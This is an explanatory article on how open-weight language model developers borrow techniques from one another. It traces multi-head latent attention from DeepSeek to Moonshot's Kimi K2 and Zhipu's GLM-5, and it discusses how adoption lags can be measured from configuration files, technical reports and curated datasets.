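# How fast techniques spread between open model developers

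## What do open model developers copy from one another?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers and adapt it with some further training, which spares them the cost of training a model from scratch (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude are available only as a service. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. More than a dozen other companies now release large open-weight models. Most of them also publish descriptions of how their models work, which their competitors read. An idea from one company's model may appear in another's after a few months, after years, or never.

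### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities by passing the tokens through a stack of similar blocks, 61 of them in DeepSeek V3. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every block changes that vector first with attention, then with a feed-forward network.

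Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the match between the current token's query q and an earlier token's key k as q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of these two vectors. It converts the scores for all earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1, then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' values. This is how a pronoun's vector picks up information about the noun it stands for. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in separate "heads". The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. It typically holds a large part of the model's parameters.

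The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache. It grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again each time the model generates another one. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, a plain design from April 2026, gives convenient numbers, which Raschka lists in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka. The model has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each. A head holds 128 numbers per key and 128 per value, at two bytes a number:

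64 layers × 8 heads × (128 + 128) numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB per token

A text that fills the model's context of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 32 GiB of cache for one user, on top of the memory for the weights. Tencent's Hy3-preview, also from April 2026, needs 320 KiB per token and accepts 262,144 tokens, so a full context needs 80 GiB. Much of what developers borrow from one another concerns attention because long contexts take so much memory.

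IBM's Granite has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set and the cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. This is grouped-query attention, or GQA. *GQA* (2023), a paper from Google Research, proposed the range between the original multi-head attention, in which every query head has its own keys and values, and multi-query attention, in which all heads share a single set. Experiments have found about the same model quality with GQA as with full multi-head attention. DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, or MLA, stores one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values. In December 2026, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted GQA or a close relative in 96 of 138 models and MLA or a close relative in 36.

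A mixture of experts, or MoE, saves computation in the feed-forward network. It replaces the single large network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer and sends each token through eight of them, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, though all of them still have to sit in memory. An MoE design therefore lets a developer build a model with far more capacity for the same amount of computation per token. DeepSeek did not invent the idea, but its models did much to revive it.

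### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). Most of the finished model's knowledge comes from this stage. The developer has to choose the architecture before pretraining, because the weights only work in the architecture they were trained in, or one close to it.

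Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions, reasons through problems and uses software tools. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. For K2, Moonshot generated a large set of artificial examples of tool use and ran reinforcement learning in both real and simulated environments.

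A developer can repeat post-training without repeating the more expensive pretraining stage. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, starts from the same pretrained base as the earlier V2.5 but has had much more reinforcement learning, as Brand and Lambert report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). A developer can therefore use a competitor's post-training idea in its next update, but usually has to wait until its next pretraining run to use an idea about attention.

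### What a release contains

A typical release consists of the weights, a configuration file, a technical report and some code to run the model. When Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the weights, the report and key parts of its training software, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

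Of these, the configuration file, usually config.json, is perhaps the most useful for tracing techniques. It lists the settings that software needs to build the model, such as the number of layers, heads and experts. Raschka uses these files and the technical reports to compare designs, as *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* describes. The files can reveal changes that the developer never announced. For example, earlier models by the French company Mistral used sliding-window attention, which restricts a token to the most recent stretch of text, but the file for Mistral Small 3.1 has the entry "sliding_window": null. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka inferred from this entry that Mistral had apparently dropped the technique, which the model's documentation does not mention.

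Developers usually don't disclose their training data. A report may give the number of tokens but very little about their content. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of that drop reflects a change in what people download, since small models for classifying and searching text dominated the earlier period. Still, most of these models are "open-weight" rather than "open source".

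Failed experiments also stay private, and this may be a larger loss to other developers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-MoE had a shared expert, as DeepSeek V3 does. Its successor Qwen3 had none, and Alibaba gave no reason. After Raschka guessed at the reason in an article, Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's developers, replied that the team had not found a significant enough improvement from the shared expert and had worried about its effect on running the model efficiently. He added that there was "no straight answer". A few months later, Qwen3-Next had a shared expert again. Developers designing models in 2025 would have wanted the measurements behind both decisions, but Lin's reply was the only information made public.

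Some developers release more than the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and NVIDIA releases most of its training data. Brand and Lambert note that Xiaomi shared some of the reinforcement learning environments for one of its models, which is rare for a model of that size, and that DeepSeek released its internal software for running models in October 2026.

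Outsiders can see a borrowed attention design in a model's configuration file, even if the developer doesn't admit to borrowing it. Borrowed data filtering methods leave no such trace, so the documented cases probably overstate how much of what developers copy is architecture.

### The main families

The table shows the largest open-weight model that Raschka lists for each family, meaning one developer's successive models. It leaves out Zhipu's GLM-5.4 of November 2026, whose licence was still unannounced. The last column shows how each model stores keys and values, though many use GQA or MLA in only some layers and a method that needs fewer computing resources in the rest. Several of the developers are large companies with another main business: Meituan delivers food, Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay, and Xiaomi makes phones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral are specialised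 AI companies.

| Developer | Family | Largest open-weight model | Total parameters | Released | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 | MLA variant |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | November 2026 | MLA |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM | GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | June 2026 | MLA |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | February 2026 | GQA |
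| MiniMax | MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | October 2026 | GQA |
| Tencent | Hy (Hunyuan) | Hy4 | 770 billion | November 2026 | MLA |
| Meituan | LongCat | LongCat-2.5 | 1.6 trillion | November 2026 | MLA |
| Ant Group | Ling | Ling 2.6 | 1 trillion | April 2026 | MLA |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | September 2026 | GQA |
| Baidu | ERNIE | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 280 billion | November 2026 | MLA |
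| Mistral | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | October 2026 | MLA |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | October 2026 | GQA |
| Google | Gemma | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | April 2026 | GQA |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | June 2026 | GQA |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | August 2025 | GQA |

Alibaba's row probably understates what the company can build. Xinhua reported that in July 2026 Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and said it would release the weights later. Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, so their rows are weak evidence of what either company can build.

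Seven developers besides DeepSeek now use DeepSeek's way of storing keys and values in their largest open model. Six are Chinese, and the seventh is Mistral. The four American companies all use grouped-query attention (GQA).

### Four kinds of adoption

People use "adopted" for quite different kinds of copying between developers. The most complete kind is reusing a whole architecture, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* describes the design as "similar to DeepSeek-V3". Raschka compared the two and found them basically the same, except that Kimi K2 has more experts and fewer attention heads. Mistral Large 3 also reused the DeepSeek-V3 architecture, in December 2025, with half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral published no technical report, so the evidence for this is the released model itself.

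Developers can reuse a model's architecture without reusing its weights. Mistral Large 3 has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which suggests that Mistral trained the model from scratch rather than starting from another model's weights. Ember-1, by the American company Fireworks, is Kimi K3 with additional post-training. It got K3's attention design along with K3's weights, so its release date is not evidence of how long another company would need to master that design.

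More often, a developer takes individual components and keeps the rest of its own model. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, has a layout much like that of the earlier GLM-4.5 but uses MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a small learned indexer to pick the earlier tokens that each new token attends to.

Developers can also copy a training method without changing the architecture. Cisco's Antares 1B has the same layers as IBM's Granite 4.0, and Cisco post-trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek that scores each answer against others to the same question. Some techniques change both training and architecture. GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 used multi-token prediction after DeepSeek V3 did. It trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of one, but it also adds a small module that some developers keep for faster generation.

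Two developers can also arrive at the same idea independently. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's paper on R1 both described using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. They appeared on the same day in January 2025, so neither team could have worked from the other's paper.

Independent development is the hardest of these to establish, because models can be similar without being related. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 closely resembles Qwen3, yet Raschka thinks its design more likely descends from the institute's own Olmo 2. Two developers may also have drawn on the same older source. Shared experts go back to a 2022 paper, well before DeepSeek V3. The best evidence of borrowing is an acknowledgement in a technical report. Without one, a small, specific match is better evidence than a broad one. GLM-4.5 has three ordinary feed-forward layers before its first MoE layer,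 a choice that first appeared in DeepSeek V3. That is a better sign of copying than their shared use of MoE, which is now found in most large open models.

The delay varies a lot, even when developers copy the same design. Kimi K2 came out seven months after DeepSeek V3, and Mistral Large 3 came out almost a year after it. DeepSeek Sparse Attention appeared in GLM-5 about five months after DeepSeek announced it in September 2025. The time it takes to copy a technique affects how long a developer can keep an advantage.

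## How did multi-head latent attention get from DeepSeek to Kimi K2?

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. Moonshot AI used it in a small model, Moonlight, in February 2025 and then in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. The delay was between two and fourteen months, depending on which releases one compares. Moonshot could read MLA's equations from the start, but it had to decide whether the design was worth copying and get it to work with its own training methods.

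### How MLA works

With ordinary multi-head attention, DeepSeek V3's 128 heads would add 128 keys and 128 values per token to the KV cache in every layer. MLA instead caches a single compressed vector, called the latent, which is much shorter than those keys and values combined. The layer can compute all of them from the latent.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the exact steps. A token arrives at the layer as a vector h of 7,168 numbers. The layer multiplies h by a "down-projection" matrix D to get a latent c of only 512 numbers:

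c = Dh

Two "up-projection" matrices, A and B, then turn the latent into a key and a value for each head i, with 128 numbers in each:

kᵢ = Aᵢc and vᵢ = Bᵢc

Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the weights, so the model learns to keep in the latent whatever its heads need.

Rebuilding the keys of all earlier tokens for every new token would be slow, but some simple algebra makes it unnecessary. Su Jianlin (2025), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, explains this step. Su is a researcher at Moonshot and the lead author of the paper that introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE). Attention scores are dot products, and a matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other:

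qᵢ · (Aᵢc) = (Aᵢᵀqᵢ) · c

The software therefore transforms the new token's query once and compares the result directly with the stored latents. Similarly, for values, it takes the weighted sum of the latents, then applies Bᵢ to that sum once.

RoPE gets in the way of this shortcut. It encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key, so that the score of two tokens depends on how far apart they are. If R is the rotation for that distance, the score becomes qᵢ · (RAᵢc). R differs from one earlier token to the next, so no single transformed query would work for all of them. DeepSeek's solution, which *DeepSeek* (2025), an overview of the company's methods, calls decoupled RoPE, is to keep position out of the latent altogether. The layer computes an extra key s of 64 numbers straight from h, rotates it and shares it among all the heads. Each head gets a matching rotated query rᵢ, and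 the score adds up the two comparisons:

score = (qᵢ · kᵢ + rᵢ · s) / √(128 + 64)

The software has to store only the latent (512 numbers) and the shared rotary key (64 numbers), a total of 576 numbers per token in each layer.

### How much memory MLA saves

Grouped-query attention (GQA) with 8 groups, as in IBM's Granite, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as MLA. Full multi-head attention in DeepSeek V3 would store 128 × (192 + 128) = 40,960 numbers, 71 times as many as MLA. Lecture slides from Tsinghua University give the same 71-fold ratio.

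Kimi K2 has 61 layers. At two bytes a number, its cache comes to:

576 numbers × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes, or about 68.6 KiB per token

A context of 131,072 tokens then takes about 8.6 GiB for one user. With 8-group GQA in the same number of layers, it would take 30.5 GiB. The 8.6 GiB figure assumes that Moonshot kept DeepSeek's latent size, which *Kimi K2* does not list among the model's differences from DeepSeek V3. Moonshot was still using the same size a year later in Kimi K3. SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, gives about 1.125 KB per token for each MLA layer in that model, which matches 576 two-byte numbers.

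MLA saves memory but requires more computation. *GLM-5* (2026) points out that when the model generates text, each head has to compare vectors of 576 numbers, rather than 128 with GQA. MLA is also harder to implement and serve. Raschka still thinks it is often the better choice for large models with long contexts, where reading the cache takes much of the time.

### Fourteen months, or two

DeepSeek-V2 was already large, with 236 billion parameters, and used 21 billion of them per token. When DeepSeek released the much larger V3 in December 2024, it kept MLA and described the design as "thoroughly validated" in V2.

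Moonshot's first published model with MLA, Moonlight, came about two months later. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) presented it on 24 February 2025. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. The paper is about Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its weights.

Copying DeepSeek's architecture allowed a rough comparison between Muon and AdamW, the optimizer that DeepSeek had used. Moonlight has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small version of V2, and Moonshot trained it on the same number of tokens, 5.7 trillion. Moonlight scored 70.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and V2-Lite scored 58.3, though differences in training data may account for some of that gap. Another advantage, according to Moonshot AI's download page for the model, was that popular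 programs for running models already supported DeepSeek V3's architecture and could therefore run Moonlight.

MLA appeared in Moonlight nine months after DeepSeek-V2 and in Kimi K2 fourteen months after it. Counting from DeepSeek-V3, the gaps were two months and seven months. The fourteen-month figure best describes how long a published idea took to get into Moonshot's flagship. Seven months is a better measure if Moonshot copied the V3 architecture as a whole, or if it had been waiting for evidence that MLA worked in a very large model. The two-month figure probably understates how long Moonshot took, because its researchers could have started working with MLA at any time after May 2024. The five months between Moonlight and K2 include K2's pretraining, which would have taken time with any attention design.

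### Why Moonshot kept DeepSeek's design

Moonshot did look for alternatives. In May, Su (2025) wrote in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades* that many designs with caches at least as large as MLA's had performed worse in Moonshot's experiments. To find out why, Su trained a series of small models with 12 layers and roughly 0.9 billion parameters on 16 billion tokens each, changing only the attention. The table shows some of the results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

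| Attention design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, 2 groups, heads of 128 | 512 | 2.750 |
| Full multi-head attention, heads of 128 | 4,096 | 2.721 |
| MLA, heads of 128 + 64 | 576 | 2.721 |
| GQA, 1 group, heads of 256 | 512 | 2.720 |
| GQA, 1 group, heads of 256, RoPE on 64 | 512 | 2.711 |
| GQA, 2 groups, heads of 256, keys also used as values | 512 | 2.708 |
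| MLA, heads of 192 + 64 | 576 | 2.705 |

MLA matched full multi-head attention with a seventh of the cache, while ordinary GQA with a similar cache did clearly worse. Wider heads made the biggest difference, and Su concluded that the earlier alternatives had failed because they all kept the usual width of 128. Rotating only part of each key also helped, so the separate rotary key may be one reason MLA performs well, even though it looks like an awkward workaround.

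In Su's experiments, a modified form of GQA, in which the same stored numbers served as both keys and values, did better than standard MLA. Its loss stayed at 2.708 even after Su compressed other matrices until the model had fewer parameters than the MLA one. MLA with wider heads did slightly better still, though in a larger model. The only benefits Su saw in switching to the modified GQA were a simpler structure and easier division of the work among several chips during generation. All of these models were tiny compared with K2.

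In July, Su added a theoretical argument for MLA. Cache size limits how fast a model can generate text, while computation limits how fast it can train or read a prompt. A designer would therefore want one wide key shared by all heads for generation, and many narrow keys for training. MLA provides both, because the software can either use the latents directly or expand them into separate keys for each head. Su thought MLA was probably the best form of full attention for a given cache size and amount of computation, but acknowledged that the argument simplifies how real hardware behaves.

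Su also wrote that, for other companies, using MLA "always feels a bit like copying DeepSeek" (in English translation), but thought it would be unwise to avoid a good design for that reason. The post appeared on 10 July 2025, just as Moonshot was releasing K2.

### What Moonshot changed

Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. This reduces the computation but not the size of the cache, since all heads in an MLA layer read the same 576 numbers. DeepSeek had given V3 about twice as many heads as layers to make better use of its chips' memory bandwidth. Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, using tools over long stretches of text, and extra heads add more computation as the text gets longer. According to *Kimi K2*, going from 64 heads to 128 would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens.

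To test how much the extra heads helped, Moonshot trained pairs of smaller models on equal numbers of tokens. One model in each pair had as many heads as layers, and the other had twice as many heads. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and Moonshot decided that this didn't justify the extra computation.

It also raised the number of routed experts from 256 to 384, while still sending each token through eight of them. In experiments with a fixed number of active experts, models with more total experts reached a lower loss for the same training computation. With K2's ratio of 48 total experts to each active one, a model needed 1.15 times less computation to reach a given loss than with DeepSeek V3's ratio of 32. Moonshot's researchers also tested a ratio of 64, but settled on 48 because more experts make the training and serving systems more complicated.

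These changes gave K2 about 54% more parameters than DeepSeek V3, although it uses fewer per token (32.6 billion against 37 billion). The experiments also show that Moonshot had a reason for departing from DeepSeek's settings. Moonshot could run these experiments on small models, well before committing to a trillion-parameter one.

### Getting MLA to work with Muon

Moonshot's choice of optimizer, Muon, caused more trouble. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in all the directions in which it changes the matrix, whereas AdamW's updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions. In Moonshot's scaling experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation, so Moonshot had a strong incentive to use it for K2.

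In larger models, however, Muon made some attention scores grow out of control. Su (2025) reports in *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey* that the largest score in Moonlight rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, it soon passed 1,000. Scores that high can destabilize training and even ruin the run.

The usual remedy is QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. It needs the complete keys, which software for MLA avoids rebuilding during generation. A company using GQA could have switched QK-Norm on, but Moonshot needed another solution. Its researchers tried lowering the learning rates for the query and key matrices, and then pulling those weights more strongly towards zero, without success. Applying QK-Norm only to the parts of the queries and keys available during generation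 controlled the scores, but the model then adapted poorly to longer texts.

They eventually decided to limit the scores directly. Their method, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each head after every training step. If that score exceeds a threshold, which Moonshot set at 100 for K2, the method shrinks the head's query and key weights. For example, if a head's largest score is 400, four times the limit, QK-Clip halves the weights that produce its ordinary queries and keys, so their dot product falls to a quarter. It doesn't change the rotary key, because all the heads share it, and instead cuts the weights for that head's rotary query to a quarter.

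Attention scores above QK-Clip's threshold of 100 began to appear after about 7,000 of K2's roughly 220,000 training steps. QK-Clip limited them until around step 70,000, when the scores in all the heads fell below the threshold and stayed there without further clipping. Moonshot completed K2's pretraining without any sudden jumps in the loss. In comparisons on small models, clipping did not substantially reduce quality, even at a much lower threshold of 30.

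Su also found very high scores in DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek had trained with AdamW, so Muon was not the only cause of the problem. Su said Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, was partly inspired by another DeepSeek technique, its method of balancing the load among experts. That method raises or lowers a router setting after each step according to how busy each expert has been.

### Zhipu's test of MLA

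Zhipu ran into a different problem when it moved from GQA to MLA for GLM-5, released in February 2026. It too was using Muon, and in its tests MLA was worse than GQA with 8 groups. *GLM-5* gives scores on four benchmarks: RACE for reading, BBH for difficult reasoning tasks, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. The last column is the plain average of the four.

| Attention design | RACE | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
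|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, 8 groups | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 | 54.8 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 | 51.6 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 53.4 |
| MLA with Muon Split and wider heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 | 53.8 |

It is unsurprising that MLA did somewhat worse, since it stores 576 numbers where this version of GQA stores 2,048. But Zhipu's researchers found that much of the gap came from how they were applying Muon. They had been treating the up-projection matrices for all the heads as single large matrices. With "Muon Split", they cut these into one small matrix per head and adjusted each update separately, so that different heads could change at different rates. This shrank the average gap to GQA from 3.2 points to 1.4. Attention scores also remained stable throughout GLM-5's pretraining, so Zhipu did not need anything like QK-Clip.

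The team says MLA with Muon Split matches GQA. That is somewhat generous, since it still trailed on three of the four benchmarks, though differences of a point or two may be noise.

Su's experiments of May 2025 applied Muon separately to each head, nine months before GLM-5. This may help explain why MLA did well in Su's tests and poorly in Zhipu's first attempt. Even someone who read Su's post could easily miss this detail, which takes up half a line in a list of settings. Zhipu's researchers present Muon Split as their own proposal, and they may well have arrived at it independently.

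Another reason Zhipu widened the heads was to reduce the computation needed for generation. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the balance of computing speed and memory bandwidth in NVIDIA's H800 chip, and Zhipu considered that number unsuitable for other hardware. It widened each head from 192 numbers to 256 and used a third fewer heads. Generation then needed less computation, training needed the same amount, and benchmark scores hardly changed.

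Zhipu and Moonshot both reduced the number of heads, and both had to change how they used Muon before MLA worked well in their largest models. They could not have learned about the problems with Muon from DeepSeek's reports, because DeepSeek had trained V3 with AdamW.

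## How can an adoption lag be measured?

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reached a second developer four months after DeepSeek published it, and another developer's flagship after fourteen months. By December 2026, 31 months after publication, it had not reached half of the main open-weight families. These are all adoption lags for the same technique, and they differ only in the event that marks the end of the lag. Comparing how fast two techniques spread requires using the same start and end events for both.

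### When the clock starts and stops

An adoption lag can be measured from the paper, the originator's first model to use the technique, its first flagship to use it, or the release of working code. MLA is a simple case because DeepSeek published the method in May 2024 together with DeepSeek-V2, its flagship at the time. For other techniques, these events can be months apart. Alibaba tried a mix of ordinary attention and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, then moved it into its main series with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Measuring from Qwen3.5 instead of Qwen3-Next would shorten every competitor's lag by five months.

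The choice of end event matters even more. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, lists MiniCPM3-4B as using MLA in September 2024. That model, from the Chinese MiniCPM family of small models, came out five months before Moonshot's Moonlight. The table uses MLA as an example to show which questions different pairs of events can help answer.

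| Start | End | Question | Lag for MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | First model from another developer | How soon can anyone else build it? | 4 months (MiniCPM3-4B) |
| Released code | First model from another developer | How much work is left once the software exists? | At most 4 months |
| Paper | First flagship from another developer | How soon does a competitor stake its main model on it? | 14 months (Kimi K2) |
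| A much larger flagship (DeepSeek-V3) | First flagship from another developer | How long do competitors wait after seeing it work at that size? | 7 months (Kimi K2) |
| Paper | Half of all families | How soon does it become normal? | More than 31 months |

The time to the first outside model depends on a single developer, usually the one that would lose least from a failed experiment, such as a team training a 4-billion-parameter model. The measured lag also depends on how thorough the search was, and overlooking MiniCPM3 would lengthen it from four months to nine. The time until half of all families adopt a technique is much less sensitive to one overlooked model, but it may take years to observe, and some techniques never reach that share.

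### Reading a configuration file

Dating these events requires knowing which models use the technique. For changes in architecture, a model's configuration file is usually enough to determine this. The table gives some entries from a copy of GLM-5's file on Hugging Face.

| Field | Value in GLM-5 | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| kv_lora_rank | 512 | MLA, with a latent of 512 numbers |
| qk_rope_head_dim | 64 | The width of the rotary part of each key |
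| n_routed_experts | 256 | MoE, with 256 routed experts per layer |
| num_experts_per_tok | 8 | How many of those experts process each token |
| num_nextn_predict_layers | 1 | Multi-token prediction (MTP), with one extra module |
| index_topk | 2,048 | DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), and how many earlier tokens it picks |
| rope_parameters (rope_scaling in many files) | default | No rescaling of positions for longer texts |

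The entries are specific enough to check against other sources. GLM-5 stores a latent of 512 numbers, a rotary key of 64 and a key of 128 for the DSA indexer, at two bytes each, in 78 layers:

(512 + 64 + 128) numbers × 2 bytes × 78 layers = 109,824 bytes, or 107.25 KiB per token

Raschka gives exactly this figure for the model's KV cache.

Some configuration fields are misleading when read alone. A GQA model's file lists fewer key-value heads than query heads, but GLM-5's file lists 64 of each, so a script that compared only these two fields would wrongly classify GLM-5 as using full multi-head attention. A missing field can also be misleading. In the Hugging Face configuration code for DeepSeek-style models, kv_lora_rank is optional and defaults to 512, so a model could use MLA without the field appearing in its file.

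The file also names the software class that builds the model, which can strongly suggest that a developer borrowed another's design. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, from June 2026, lists DeepseekV3ForCausalLM for the text model, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's documentation page *Moonlight* lists the same class for an earlier Moonshot model.

The rope_scaling entry in a model's config file can show how its developer extended its context. Kimi K2.7-Code uses YaRN, a method for stretching RoPE over longer texts, with an original length of 4,096 tokens and a factor of 64, which gives a context of 262,144 tokens. Zhipu extended GLM-5's context from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000 in a later stage of pretraining, but the model's file still has the "default" setting. YaRN in a config file is therefore good evidence that the developer used it, but a model without that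 entry may still have been trained on shorter texts first.

MTP has the same problem. *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu trained the model with three MTP layers that share one set of parameters, but the file records only one layer. Alibaba's original Qwen3.8-27B has an MTP module, but Nous Research's fine-tuned version does not. A model trained with MLA cannot run without it, whereas a developer can train with MTP and leave the module out of the release. A missing MTP module is therefore weaker evidence that the developer didn't use the technique.

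### What the file leaves out

Training methods leave almost no trace in a model's file. GLM-5's file, for example, contains nothing about the Muon optimizer or the Muon Split method that made MLA competitive in Zhipu's tests. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code have identical architectures, yet Moonshot reports that K2.7-Code uses about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6. For a reinforcement learning method such as GRPO, the only evidence is usually what the developer chooses to publish about it, so the records used to measure lags are less reliable for training methods than for architectures.

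The file also doesn't show when the developer made its decision. Tencent released Hy3-preview with GQA in April 2026 and Hy4-preview with MLA in August. Hy4-preview has more than twice as many parameters, so Tencent must have pretrained it separately, and it had probably chosen MLA by the time Hy3-preview came out. Anyone checking in April would have counted Tencent among the companies that had not adopted MLA. The release date is only the latest possible date for the decision. The time between reading about a technique and deciding to use it is shorter than the lag measured to the release date, by at least the length of a training run.

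Technical reports could fill some of these gaps, but they contain mistakes. The text of *GLM-5* gives the layer count as 80, but a table in the same report lists 3 dense layers, 75 MoE layers and 1 MTP layer, a total of 78 without the MTP layer or 79 with it. The configuration file and NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)* both give 78. The configuration file is more trustworthy on this point because software uses it to build the model, and the weights wouldn't match a model with the wrong number of layers.

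That rule doesn't hold for every setting. For Ling 3.1 Flash, Ant Group reports a context of one million tokens while the file gives 262,144. A model can accept longer texts than its default setting allows, so both numbers may be right.

### The gallery and the survey

Two datasets cover most of the well-known open-weight models. Raschka's gallery has a card for each of 138 models. The survey by Tan and colleagues has 59 release records from 14 model families and stops at 22 September 2026. Tan and colleagues grouped models released together if they had the same attention design, and marked undisclosed designs as undisclosed.

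The share of gallery models that use MLA, 26%, is a poor measure of how many developers have adopted it. Raschka notes that the totals count cards, not families, and that one model can appear in several categories. The 36 MLA cards come from 13 developers, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu account for half of the cards. Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code each have a card, though Moonshot chose the attention design only once. Fireworks' Ember-1 also has a card, but its attention design came with Kimi K3's weights.

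An automated count has to detect such derivatives, or it would count the copy of GLM-5 described above, which someone other than Zhipu uploaded, as a separate model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, identifies derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. This works only if the uploader filled in the tag. Missing files are another obstacle. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) looked for configuration files for 515,480 models on the site and got usable ones for 61.9%.

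A count of adoptions should include derivative models, but credit each one only with what its developer changed. Naive-N0.5-Flash derives from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, but its developer replaced the global attention layers with a version of DSA. It therefore counts as an adoption of DSA but not of GQA, which it inherited. A separately trained model should be credited with its whole design. Soofi S, a German-English model, has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but its developers trained their model separately on their own data. They chose the design, even though they changed nothing in it.

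Both datasets are hand-picked. Tan and colleagues call theirs "purposively curated rather than exhaustive", and Raschka also selects which models to include. Both omit models that matter for MLA. The gallery has no card for DeepSeek-V2, MiniCPM3 or Meituan's LongCat-Flash, so anyone relying on the gallery alone would date Meituan's first MLA model to January 2026, four months too late. The survey omits Mistral Large 3 and lists Mistral only with GQA. Neither dataset includes Moonlight. The survey does include the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, which the gallery lacks.

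The two also disagree about dates. Raschka puts both Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, while the survey puts Gemma 4 in July and DeepSeek V4 in June. The survey also dates MiniMax-M2 to May 2026, three months after Raschka's date for its successor, M2.5. Tan and colleagues may have used the publication dates of later technical reports. An error of two or three months hardly matters for a lag of two years, but it could make an estimate useless for a technique that spread in four months.

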